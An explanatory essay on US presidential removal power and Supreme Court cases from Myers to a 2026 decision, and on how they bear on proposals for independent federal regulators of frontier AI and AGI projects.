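# Presidential removal power and the independence of agencies overseeing frontier AI

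## How US agencies are made independent, and who oversees frontier AI

The removal power is the president's power to dismiss officials in the executive branch, the part of the US government that carries out the law. For more than a century Congress tried to limit that power for certain agencies. It put several people in charge instead of one, gave them fixed terms, and let the president dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Agencies designed this way are called independent agencies. The Federal Reserve is the best known, and others regulate securities markets and nuclear reactors.

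The Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) notes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that, until recently, an independent agency was one of the most popular proposals for governing artificial intelligence. Its appeal is that someone other than the sitting president would decide which models are safe to release. Independence matters more for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and most of all for an AGI project, a single program run or directed by the US government to build it. If Congress put AGI or its regulation under an independent board, could a president still command that board?

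In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had protected members of independent boards from being fired, so a president can now fire the heads of almost any agency that enforces the law against private parties. The Federal Reserve kept its protection. It is not yet clear how much control over an agency the power to fire its heads gives a president, or whether Congress could make agencies independent in another way that courts would uphold.

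### What the Constitution provides

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power," which is the power to carry out the law, in a president. It also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." People who think the president must control everyone in the executive branch base their argument on these two clauses. According to Perry and Wilson's *Independence and the Executive Branch*, defenders of independent agencies rely instead on the Necessary and Proper Clause of Article I, which lets Congress pass the laws needed to put the government's powers into effect. They read it as allowing Congress to shape the departments it creates, including by deciding when the president can dismiss the people who run them.

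The rules on appointment are more definite than those on removal. The president nominates senior officers and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court, or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers" without that consent.

A principal officer is a senior official, such as an agency head, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. An inferior officer also exercises federal authority, but under a principal officer's supervision. The Secretary of Commerce is a principal officer. The director of a testing center inside the Commerce Department is an inferior officer, if the job carries enough authority to make its holder an officer at all. Civil service law covers ordinary employees, who rank below both.

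Members of an AI board would be principal officers if they could license models or issue binding rules and had no superior except the president. The president would then have to nominate them. Congress could require certain qualifications and the Senate could reject a nominee, but neither could appoint its own choice.

Impeachment is the only method the Constitution expressly provides for dismissing officials. The House of Representatives brings charges, and the Senate can convict, by a two-thirds vote, for treason, bribery or other "high Crimes and Misdemeanors." No clause covers the far more common case of a president wanting to remove an official who has committed no crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), delegates to the Constitutional Convention did not mention the removal power either.

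Early in the nineteenth century, courts began to fill the gap with a default rule that whoever appoints an official can also dismiss that official, unless a statute provides otherwise. Removal under this rule is called at-will removal, because it can be for any reason or none. A statute that limits the permitted reasons for dismissal gives the official for-cause protection. Most of the litigation since has been about when Congress may pass such a statute.

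### The usual design of an independent agency

An ordinary executive department has a single head, a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Congress departed from that model in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, and again with the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. According to Perry and Wilson, the aim was to keep partisanship, corruption and presidential whim out of the regulation of business and banking.

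The FTC illustrates the standard features of an independent agency. It has five commissioners, so no one person decides alone and a president who wins over one commissioner gains only one vote. Commissioners serve seven-year terms that end at different times, which slows a president's efforts to gain a majority but doesn't prevent them from succeeding. Just under three seats open up on average in a four-year presidential term, not counting resignations, so a new president inherits a commission that predecessors chose and normally gains a majority only late in the term.

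The law also caps each party at three of the five seats. Commissioners from the minority party can see the agency's files, argue in its meetings and publish dissents, though they cannot outvote the majority.

The other features of independence depended on for-cause protection. The FTC's statute allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," which does not include a disagreement over policy. Justice George Sutherland explained in the 1935 case that a person who holds office only at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain" independence against the other's will.

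Without protection from removal, an agency's other safeguards remain in law but are much weaker. A seven-year term gives members little security if the president can fire them at any time. The party cap limits how many members can belong to one party, but it doesn't require the president to fill the other seats, so the president can fire the minority members and leave their seats empty. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act, limits this tactic somewhat, but the Congressional Research Service notes that many commissions have no quorum requirement in statute.

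Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, defends agency independence in *What does it mean for an agency to be independent?* (2025), beginning with the Federal Reserve. President Nixon pressed the Fed to lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and Protect Democracy blames the result for the stagflation of the following decade. Two of its other examples are closer to AI. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, which can mean criticizing officials or powerful donors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees a technology whose accidents could do harm for centuries. In each case, a politician may gain now from a decision that does harm later. The same could be true of releasing a dangerous AI model.

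Independence also makes agencies less accountable to voters, who cannot remove a commissioner. A president elected to change a policy may spend years facing a board that resists. Wilf-Townsend, who regrets the loss of the independent agency as an option, grants that electoral accountability requires some oversight by elected officials, and that such oversight will always mix politics into policy. For-cause protection let Congress adjust the degree of political influence for each agency.

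### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The US has no independent agency for AI. Several federal officials oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They acquired this role in different ways, and the president can dismiss the leaders of every body involved.

The closest body to a specialist overseer of frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which evaluates models and develops voluntary standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its emphasis in 2025. Neither step needed a vote in Congress, because the center had no statute of its own. It has very little independence, since the commerce secretary can redirect it by announcement.

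The FTC Act is a general statute that bars unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. It applies to AI developers as it does to companies in other industries. The FTC can bring a case if a developer misleads customers about its product, but it has no mandate to test a model before release or to decide whether anyone should build it.

National security officials hold the strongest powers over frontier AI, though Congress wrote most of those powers for other purposes. In 2026 the Secretary of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Secretary of Commerce used export controls to force its most capable models offline temporarily. The White House has its own task force, the SI Force ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI). It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim,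 Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The administration has also argued against creating a more specialized AI regulator. In September 2026, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting co-hosted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. According to the news site Forkast, the principles advise governments against creating new AI regulators and favor applying each sector's existing rules.

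### Proposals for a federal AI regulator

Congress has had proposals for a new body since 2023, and most of them leave the president in charge of it.

The earliest proposal is the exception, at least in its wording. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework whose first item was a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body." AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is an archived copy of the full text. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with the body, which would make licenses conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Wilf-Townsend recalls that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year.

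The framework describes the body as independent but provides no mechanism for that independence. It does not specify who would head the body, who could dismiss that person, the number of members, their terms or the grounds for removal. The conflict-of-interest rules address independence from the companies, which is a separate problem from independence from the president. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.

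Later bills specified how oversight would work and placed it in ordinary departments. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment if their training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The president would appoint an under secretary with national security experience to run the office, with the Senate's consent. The provision creating the post sets no term and no limit on dismissal, so under the default rule the president could dismiss the under secretary at will.

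Hawley took a similar path. Two years after calling for an independent body, he proposed giving the work to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. The bill text on Congress.wiki bars a developer from deploying an advanced system without complying, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for noncompliance at a minimum of $1 million a day.

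By September 2026, lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Saxena found that eleven cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

One discussion draft would put an inferior officer in charge of CAISI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Roll Call covered in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would establish CAISI in statute, provide $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion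 Draft)*. CAISI would license private organizations to audit the large developers, and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Under the default rule, the secretary could dismiss the director. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2026 the Supreme Court left open whether the president could do so directly. This may not matter much in practice, since the president can tell the secretary to dismiss the director and can dismiss a secretary who refuses.

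Three stronger bills were before Congress at the start of December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model is released. Whoever runs it day to day, the regulator would sit in a department whose secretary the president can fire at will. The bills would therefore give the government much more power over AI companies, and the president could influence how that power is used.

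The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which covers AGI as most people use the term. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

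A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. Companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a model and obtain its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar describe the department as a cabinet-level agency and do not mention any protection against removal for its head. If it followed the usual pattern, it would be led by a single secretary, whom the president would nominate and could remove at will. A board of AI experts would supply "independent scientific and technical advice," but the department would make the decisions.

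That choice of structure affects the bill's pause on advanced AI, which would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would begin immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by delaying nominations, or shorten it by appointing a secretary willing to write minimal rules quickly and replacing one who was not.

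The department would also have wide reach. The bill bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that models already in use have such traits by the sponsors' own description. If so, the secretary's enforcement decisions would affect every leading developer from the first day.

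Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI) should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill.

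## The removal cases from Myers to Seila Law, 1926 to 2021

The modern case law on the removal power begins with a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

### Myers and Humphrey's Executor

President Woodrow Wilson appointed Frank Myers to a four-year term as postmaster in July 1917. In early 1920 Myers refused a demand to resign, and Wilson dismissed him without asking the Senate. That broke an 1876 statute, which required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster as well as to appoint one. Myers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court after his death.

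Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the 1926 opinion striking down the statute. The vote was 6–3, according to Gordon's *Myers v. United States*. Taft reasoned that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, so they must be able to choose people to act for them. He argued that because presidents are responsible for what those people do, they must also be able to dismiss anyone they can no longer answer for. He found support for this view in a 1789 congressional debate.

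Lawyers have read *Myers* in two ways. On the narrow reading, Congress may not give itself a part in dismissals, as it did by requiring the Senate's consent. On the broad reading, Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss officials, even with a statute that leaves the decision to the president and only requires a good reason.

Nine years later the Court chose the narrow reading. President Herbert Hoover had reappointed William Humphrey to the FTC for a term ending in September 1938. *Quo Vadis—Federal Trade Commission?* (Braden 2026) portrays Humphrey as an obstacle to the New Deal who had vowed to approve only commission actions that helped business. President Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign in July 1933. In a second letter Roosevelt wrote that "your mind and my mind" did not go along together on the commission's policies, and in October he fired Humphrey. Policy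 disagreement was not among the grounds for removal in the FTC's statute. Humphrey died four months after the firing, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice Sutherland's opinion depended on how it classified the FTC's work. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" and left the commission to fill in the details. The commission also investigated companies, reported to Congress, heard complaints, and could advise courts on antitrust remedies. Sutherland called these duties "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commissioners exercised no part of the executive power. On this view, *Myers* covered only "purely executive officers" such as postmasters. The Court left cases that fell between the two categories for later decisions.

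The classification was weak from the start. A body that accuses companies of breaking a statute, holds hearings and orders them to stop is carrying out the law in any ordinary sense, even if it needs an appeals court to enforce its orders, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 1935. But Congress found the result very useful. In 2010, Justice Stephen Breyer counted 48 agencies whose heads the president could remove only for cause.

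### Wiener, Morrison and the two layers of protection

The Court applied *Humphrey's Executor* in *Wiener v. United States* (1958), again unanimously. The War Claims Commission's three members decided claims for compensation arising from the Second World War. According to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court found that Congress had wanted the commissioners to judge those claims free of political control, so the president could not dismiss them without cause. This was an easier case than the FTC's, because deciding individual claims is what courts do. A tribunal that heard appeals from companies denied an AI license would resemble the War Claims Commission, but the agency that wrote the licensing rules and prosecuted violations would not.

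*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 allowed the counsel to investigate and prosecute alleged crimes by high-ranking officials. Prosecution is a core executive function, so the law would have failed under the categories set out in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court upheld it because it no longer treated those categories as decisive.

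The Court upheld the law with one dissent and dropped the categories. It conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as executive, "at least to some degree." The new test was whether a limit on removal impeded the president's ability to perform his constitutional duty. The Court found that this limit did not, because the executive branch could still dismiss a counsel who was incompetent or broke the law. Justice Antonin Scalia observed in dissent that the Court had thrown out the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. The result of that case still stood, and the new test gave Congress more room to limit removal.

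The justices disputed for decades which officials *Morrison* allowed Congress to protect from at-will removal. The independent counsel was an inferior officer with a narrow assignment. Chief Justice John Roberts later treated that status as essential to the ruling, which would confine *Morrison* to minor officials. Kagan read the test as applying to every official, and pointed out that the word "inferior" appears in only one sentence of the eight pages on removal. If Kagan was right, Congress could have protected the members of an AI licensing board under *Morrison* alone.

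In 2010, the Court began to move back toward the broad reading of *Myers*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause, and the president could remove the SEC's commissioners only for good cause. The board inspected an accounting firm, published a critical report on it and opened a formal investigation. The firm responded by challenging the board's constitutionality, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010).

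The firm won on that question 5–4. When an official has one layer of protection, the president can still judge whether there is good cause for dismissal. With two layers, the president could neither make that judgment about a board member nor delegate it to someone who had to follow the president's orders. Roberts, writing for the majority, called this a "new situation" and refused to extend the earlier precedents to it. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the SEC commissioners' protection in place. The board continued to operate, but the commissioners could now fire its members at will.

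The lawsuit also showed that a company under investigation, such as the accounting firm, can bring these cases, and not only officials who lost their jobs, as Myers and Humphrey had. An AI developer facing an unwelcome audit could challenge its regulator in the same way.

### Seila Law

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, called in 2007 for a new consumer finance regulator led by several members, and the Obama administration later proposed one. In 2010 Congress instead put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) under a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only on the three grounds in the FTC's statute. The director enforced 19 federal statutes, issued binding rules and could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bureau's budget of more than half a billion dollars a year came from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual appropriations.

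In 2017 the CFPB demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that provided legal services to people in debt. The firm refused, arguing that the director's protection from removal was unconstitutional. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and the CFPB's own director, Kathleen Kraninger, agreed with the firm, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the statute.

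On June 29, 2020, the Court ruled against the CFPB's structure by 5–4. Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh. He took removal at will as the general rule and recognized two exceptions:

- *Humphrey's Executor* allowed protection for "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power."
- *Morrison* allowed it for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy or administration.

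The CFPB director was clearly not an inferior officer. The director was also one person rather than a body of experts drawn from both parties, and the director's power to seek large penalties in court was executive. The remaining question was whether to create another exception for a single director.

Roberts refused, for reasons of history and structure. He found only four earlier cases in which Congress had protected a lone agency head. One lasted a year during the Civil War. The other three dated from 1978 or later, had drawn constitutional objections and involved much weaker powers. On structure, he argued that the Constitution divides power everywhere except in the presidency, and makes the president answer to voters. A protected director held concentrated power without colleagues to persuade or an election to face. The five-year term made this worse, since a president elected in 2028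 might never appoint a director. The bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve also made it worse, by taking away the president's influence over its budget. But Roberts held that the protection from removal made the structure invalid even without these two features.

The ruling left existing commissions' protection from removal uncertain. Roberts defined the exception by the powers the Court believed the FTC had in 1935, and added that the 1935 Court's view of those powers "has not withstood the test of time." Few modern commissions fit that definition. The SEC, for example, brought 862 enforcement actions in 2019. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, wrote that the Court had now repudiated almost every aspect of *Humphrey's Executor* and should overrule the rest in a future case. The Court did so six years later in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

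#### What happened to the agency

Seila Law also argued that the invalid clause invalidated the whole agency, which would have ended the agency's demand for documents. This raised the issue of severability, the rule that lets a court strike out an invalid clause and leave the rest of a statute in force.

Seven justices, including the four who thought the director's removal protection was valid, voted to sever it from the rest of the statute. Roberts asked whether Congress would have preferred a CFPB under the president's control to no CFPB at all. The statute's general severability clause pointed to keeping the agency, and so did the consequences of closing it. One of the regulators that had given up powers to the CFPB no longer existed, and the others lacked the staff and money to take over its work. The Court therefore struck down only the director's protection. It sent the case back for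 a lower court to decide whether an acting director, answerable to the president, had validly approved the demand.

The firm had argued that Congress might not have given the CFPB its own source of money if it had known the president would control the bureau. Roberts replied that Congress's preference for an independent bureau did not show that it would rather have no bureau at all. Thomas objected that the Court was guessing. He said that striking out the CFPB's power to enforce its demands would have cured the violation in this case just as well, and he would simply have ruled for the firm.

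Thomas objected to a real drawback of the Court's approach. Congress had granted the CFPB unusual powers and funding on the understanding that it would be independent. After the ruling, the agency kept both, but the president could fire its director at will.

#### Kagan's dissent

Kagan, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor, rejected both the majority's framework and its result. She argued that the Constitution leaves the design of agencies largely to Congress. She read the precedents as letting Congress protect officials from dismissal as long as presidents could still perform their own constitutional duties, not as a general rule against such protection with two exceptions. Because the CFPB director had the same kind of power as the FTC's commissioners and the same protection, she thought the case should have been easy.

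Kagan also attacked the distinction between one director and several commissioners. The majority worried about officials escaping the president's control, but she argued that one director is easier to supervise than five commissioners, because the president knows whom to blame and has only one person to persuade or, with good cause, dismiss. Congress had often chosen commissions because they are better at resisting presidents. Roberts's rule therefore allowed commissions while striking down the structure that a president could control more easily.

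Roberts's structural argument was partly about liberty, since a director with no colleagues can act alone against private citizens. Kagan answered that the majority had no evidence that commissions use their power more gently, and that no court had struck down a statute for concentrating power in a single director. On presidential control, Kagan had the stronger argument, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. If the Constitution requires officials to answer to the president, and commissions answer less readily than directors, then protecting commissioners from removal is a greater violation than protecting a single director.

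Even Kagan accepted that Congress could not stop presidents from firing their close military and diplomatic advisers, because the Constitution gives presidents their own duties in war and foreign affairs. Roberts saw no basis for this distinction, since the same article of the Constitution also charges the president with executing the laws. The distinction matters for AI because a president could argue that the head of an AGI project run for national defense belongs with the military advisers. It would be much harder to argue this about a consumer-protection regulator for chatbots.

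### Collins v. Yellen

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The FHFA too had a single director whom the president could remove only for cause. Shareholders in the companies sued over the "net-worth sweep," which sent the companies' profits to the Treasury.

The Court struck down the FHFA director's removal protection by 7–2, according to Ballotpedia's *Collins v. Yellen*, with Kagan in the majority this time. In *Seila Law* a year earlier, Roberts had distinguished the FHFA as an agency that mainly regulated government-sponsored companies and had nothing like the CFPB's authority. The Court now held that Congress could not protect a single director from removal even when the agency's authority was narrower.

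The shareholders gained little from winning this point. They wanted the Court to undo the sweep, but eight justices held that the director's acts were not void, because the director had been properly appointed. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional but Declines to Unwind the Net Worth Sweep*, the shareholders could still get relief if they showed that the protection had harmed them. They might do so if, for example, the president had said he disapproved of the sweep and would have fired the director had the statute allowed it. Nielson (2021), in *Three Views of the Administrative State*, notes that this requirement applies at least to claims for retrospective relief, or relief for what an agency has already done. Presidents seldom make such statements about a single agency decision, so most challengers would struggle to meet the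 requirement.

The president, by contrast, benefited immediately. Within an hour of the ruling, a White House official said President Joe Biden intended to replace FHFA director Mark Calabria, a Trump appointee, with someone who "reflects the administration's values" (Howe, 2021, *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*).

### Drafting an AI agency in 2023

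When Blumenthal and Hawley called for an "independent oversight body" in September 2023, these decisions had already ruled out the simplest design, a single administrator in charge of AI licensing who is protected from removal. Congress also could not require the Senate's consent to a dismissal. If it placed an AI board inside an existing commission such as the FTC, it could not protect both the board's members and the commissioners above them from removal.

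A separate commission still looked lawful. *Humphrey's Executor* remained in force, and in *Seila Law* Roberts had suggested that Congress could respond by making the CFPB a multimember agency. Perry and Wilson, writing before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, also concluded that multimember agencies had kept their removal protection. A drafter could therefore have copied the FTC's design, including its for-cause protection.

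The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court: President May Remove CFPB Director at Will* (2020) had warned Congress that current precedent allowed removal protection in only two limited circumstances. A commission that studied AI models and reported to Congress would have fitted the Court's account of the 1935 FTC. One that licensed models, wrote binding rules and fined developers would have had the powers to be effective, but those powers would have put its independence at risk by making it look much more like the CFPB with extra members.

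Congress could also have used the exception for inferior officers, perhaps by protecting from removal a chief evaluator who tested models and reported the results to a cabinet secretary. The evaluator would have been harder to fire for an unwelcome finding, but the secretary, and so in practice the president, would still have decided whether to release the model.

Whichever design Congress chose, it needed to plan for losing in court. Under the approach in *Seila Law*, if a court struck down an AI commission's removal clause, the commission would probably keep its power to license and block models, but the president could dismiss its commissioners at will. Since the severability test depends on what Congress would have wanted, the statute could have provided that the licensing power would lapse if the commissioners lost their protection. That would have kept the power out of the president's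 hands but left no one to license the models.

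## The unitary executive theory and the case against it

The broad reading of *Myers* depends on the unitary executive theory, the view that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Its supporters argue in four steps:

1. The Constitution vests all the executive power in one person, the president.
2. Officials who carry out the law use the president's power, not power of their own.
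3. The president can control how they use it only by being able to dismiss them at will.
4. Congress therefore cannot limit dismissals, because it cannot take away a power that the Constitution gives the president.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The historical evidence for a single president is strong, but it is much weaker for the claim that Congress cannot limit dismissals.

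### Removing, directing and deciding

Supporters of the theory disagree about how much control it gives the president. The mildest version lets the president remove officials. A stronger version also lets the president direct their decisions, so that they must obey any lawful order. The strongest version lets the president make a decision personally, even where a statute assigns it to another official.

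Suppose a statute let the commerce secretary approve AI models for release, and the secretary refused one that the president favored. A president who could only remove officials would have to fire the secretary and find a replacement willing to sign, which takes time and attracts attention. A president who could also direct officials could order the secretary to approve the model, and a refusal would break the law. A president with the power to decide personally could sign the approval without the secretary.

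Andrew Jackson used removal in his fight against the Bank of the United States. As Harrison recounts in *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power*, Jackson dismissed his Treasury secretary to appoint one who would carry out his policy.

Thomas Jefferson seems to have believed that the executive could remove officials but could not direct all of them. As governor of Virginia in 1780, he called removal "inherent" in the executive. As president in 1808, he wrote that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the work of the comptroller of the Treasury, although the comptroller had no formal protection from removal. In practice the two powers are hard to separate, since officials have good reason to obey a president who can fire them.

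Before she became a justice, Elena Kagan argued in "Presidential Administration" (2001) that when Congress gives a decision to an ordinary executive official, courts should usually assume that the president may direct it. Her claim was about how to read statutes, so Congress could still make an agency independent.

*Slaughter* concerned a firing, but its reasoning extends beyond removal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that such officers "exercise the President's power, not their own." If so, they seem to have little basis for refusing a lawful order about how to use that power. The main limit on presidential control has been practical, because one person cannot supervise the whole government. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could make such supervision feasible.

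### What "the executive Power" includes

The framers chose a single president. In 1787 most states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. At the Constitutional Convention, Edmund Randolph wanted three executives and called a single one the "foetus of monarchy." James Wilson replied that three would fight constantly. On June 4 the delegates voted seven states to three for a single executive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026).

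That vote did not determine which powers came with the office. On one view, "the executive Power" meant the powers of the British king, except those the Constitution limited or gave to someone else. On this view, the president can remove his officers because the king could remove his.

The British evidence does not fit this argument well. Wilson, a leading advocate of a single executive, told the Convention that the king's prerogatives were not "a proper guide" to executive power. William Blackstone, whose account of English law was widely read in America, did not list a general power of removal among those prerogatives. He wrote that sheriffs served at the king's pleasure but that coroners held office for life unless removed for cause. Parliament could also protect royal officials from removal, as it did judges in 1701. Bamzai and Prakash (2023), in *The Executive Power of Removal*, defend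 the president's removal power but accept that Parliament could override the usual rule of service at the king's pleasure. Any removal power the president inherited from the king was therefore one that a legislature could limit.

A narrower view is that executive power is just the power to carry out the law. Nelson (2025) takes this view in *Must Administrative Officers Serve at the President's Pleasure?* and concludes that presidents have only the means of enforcement that the law provides. Congress decides what resources the executive branch gets, and Nelson thinks it may also decide when the president can dismiss officials.

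The essay attracted attention because Nelson is an originalist, someone who interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, and once clerked for Justice Thomas. Ernst (2025), in *Liptak on Nelson's Originialist Defense of Humphrey's Executor*, notes that the law professor William Baude called the essay a "bombshell." Another law professor, Richard Pildes, said it raised serious questions about any originalist case for the ruling the Court was then expected to make.

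The Convention said little about removal, and its records do not resolve the disagreement. In August 1787 Gouverneur Morris proposed five department secretaries who would serve at the president's pleasure, but Harrison found no sign that the Convention acted on the proposal. The proposal shows what one influential delegate expected, and perhaps what others took for granted, but the Constitution contains no such rule.

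### Officials as the president's deputies

The best founding-era support for the claim that officials use the president's power comes from *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to argue for ratifying the Constitution. In No. 72, Hamilton described the people who manage the government's business as "assistants or deputies" of the president and said they should be "subject to his superintendence."

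Harrison argues from the structure of the Constitution, which gives executive power to one person yet plainly expects many people to carry out the law. Both make sense if those people work for the president, much as a company's employees work for its directors. Leonard White, a historian of American administration whom Harrison quotes, found that the first administrations worked on this principle. Under "Federalist orthodoxy," White wrote, the president was "undisputed master" of the executive branch.

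Nelson replies that Congress creates each office and defines its duties. The president must then commission every properly appointed officer, and the commission confers or confirms that officer's own executive power. Nelson sees nothing in Article II that lets the president take that power back at will or dictate its use.

Nelson also relies on the Opinions Clause, which lets the president require written opinions from department heads about their duties. If presidents could already give department heads any order they liked, the clause would seem unnecessary. Harrison answers that giving advice is a separate task from running a department, so a president might need the clause to demand advice. This shows that the clause could be consistent with presidential control, but not that the framers intended such control.

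#### The early boards

In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sotomayor pointed to three boards from the 1790s as evidence that Congress could give executive work to officials outside the president's full control.

Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission in 1790 to stabilize the national debt. Its five members were three cabinet secretaries, the vice president and the chief justice. The Mint Board, established in 1792, also included the chief justice. Since presidents cannot fire a chief justice or a vice president, Sotomayor considered these boards at least partly independent. Roberts replied that a president could have taken either official off a board without removing them from their main office. Sotomayor answered that there is no evidence that this ever happened, and that the president could not have filled the seat with another chief justice or vice president.

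Roberts's reply assumes the removal power that is in dispute. But the president could fire three of the Sinking Fund Commission's five members, and so could always control a majority. The example therefore supports giving some seats to people the president cannot fire, but not protecting a whole board.

The Revolutionary War Debt Commission is a better precedent for Sotomayor. Its three members settled accounts between the federal government and the states, and no one could review their decisions. The 1790 statute said they would stay in office until July 1792 and did not mention removal. Roberts took this to mean that the president could remove them at any time. Sotomayor cited research finding that, at the time, a fixed term normally ruled out earlier dismissal.

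An 1820 statute supports her interpretation. It gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, a qualification Congress would hardly have needed if a fixed term gave no protection. Still, the debt commissioners are a limited precedent for a modern regulator because they decided claims, as the War Claims Commission in *Wiener* did, and did not write rules for an industry.

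### Whether control requires removal

Roberts argued that if presidents could not fire their deputies, the deputies could use the president's power against the president's wishes, destroying the unity that Hamilton praised in *Federalist* No. 70. But in No. 77 Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officers. He presented this as an advantage, because it would stop a new president from replacing officials wholesale. At the time, Hamilton evidently thought a single president did not need sole control over removal.

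Roberts suggested that by "displace" Hamilton may have meant "replace." An episode in 1789 makes this unlikely. Representative William Loughton Smith quoted the passage in the House to argue that removals required the Senate's consent. The next day, according to a letter from Smith that the Congressional Research Service quotes, a colleague sent him a note saying that Hamilton had changed his mind and now thought the president alone should have the power. Smith added pointedly that Hamilton was a candidate to run the Treasury. If Smith had misread the passage, Hamilton would not have needed to change his mind.

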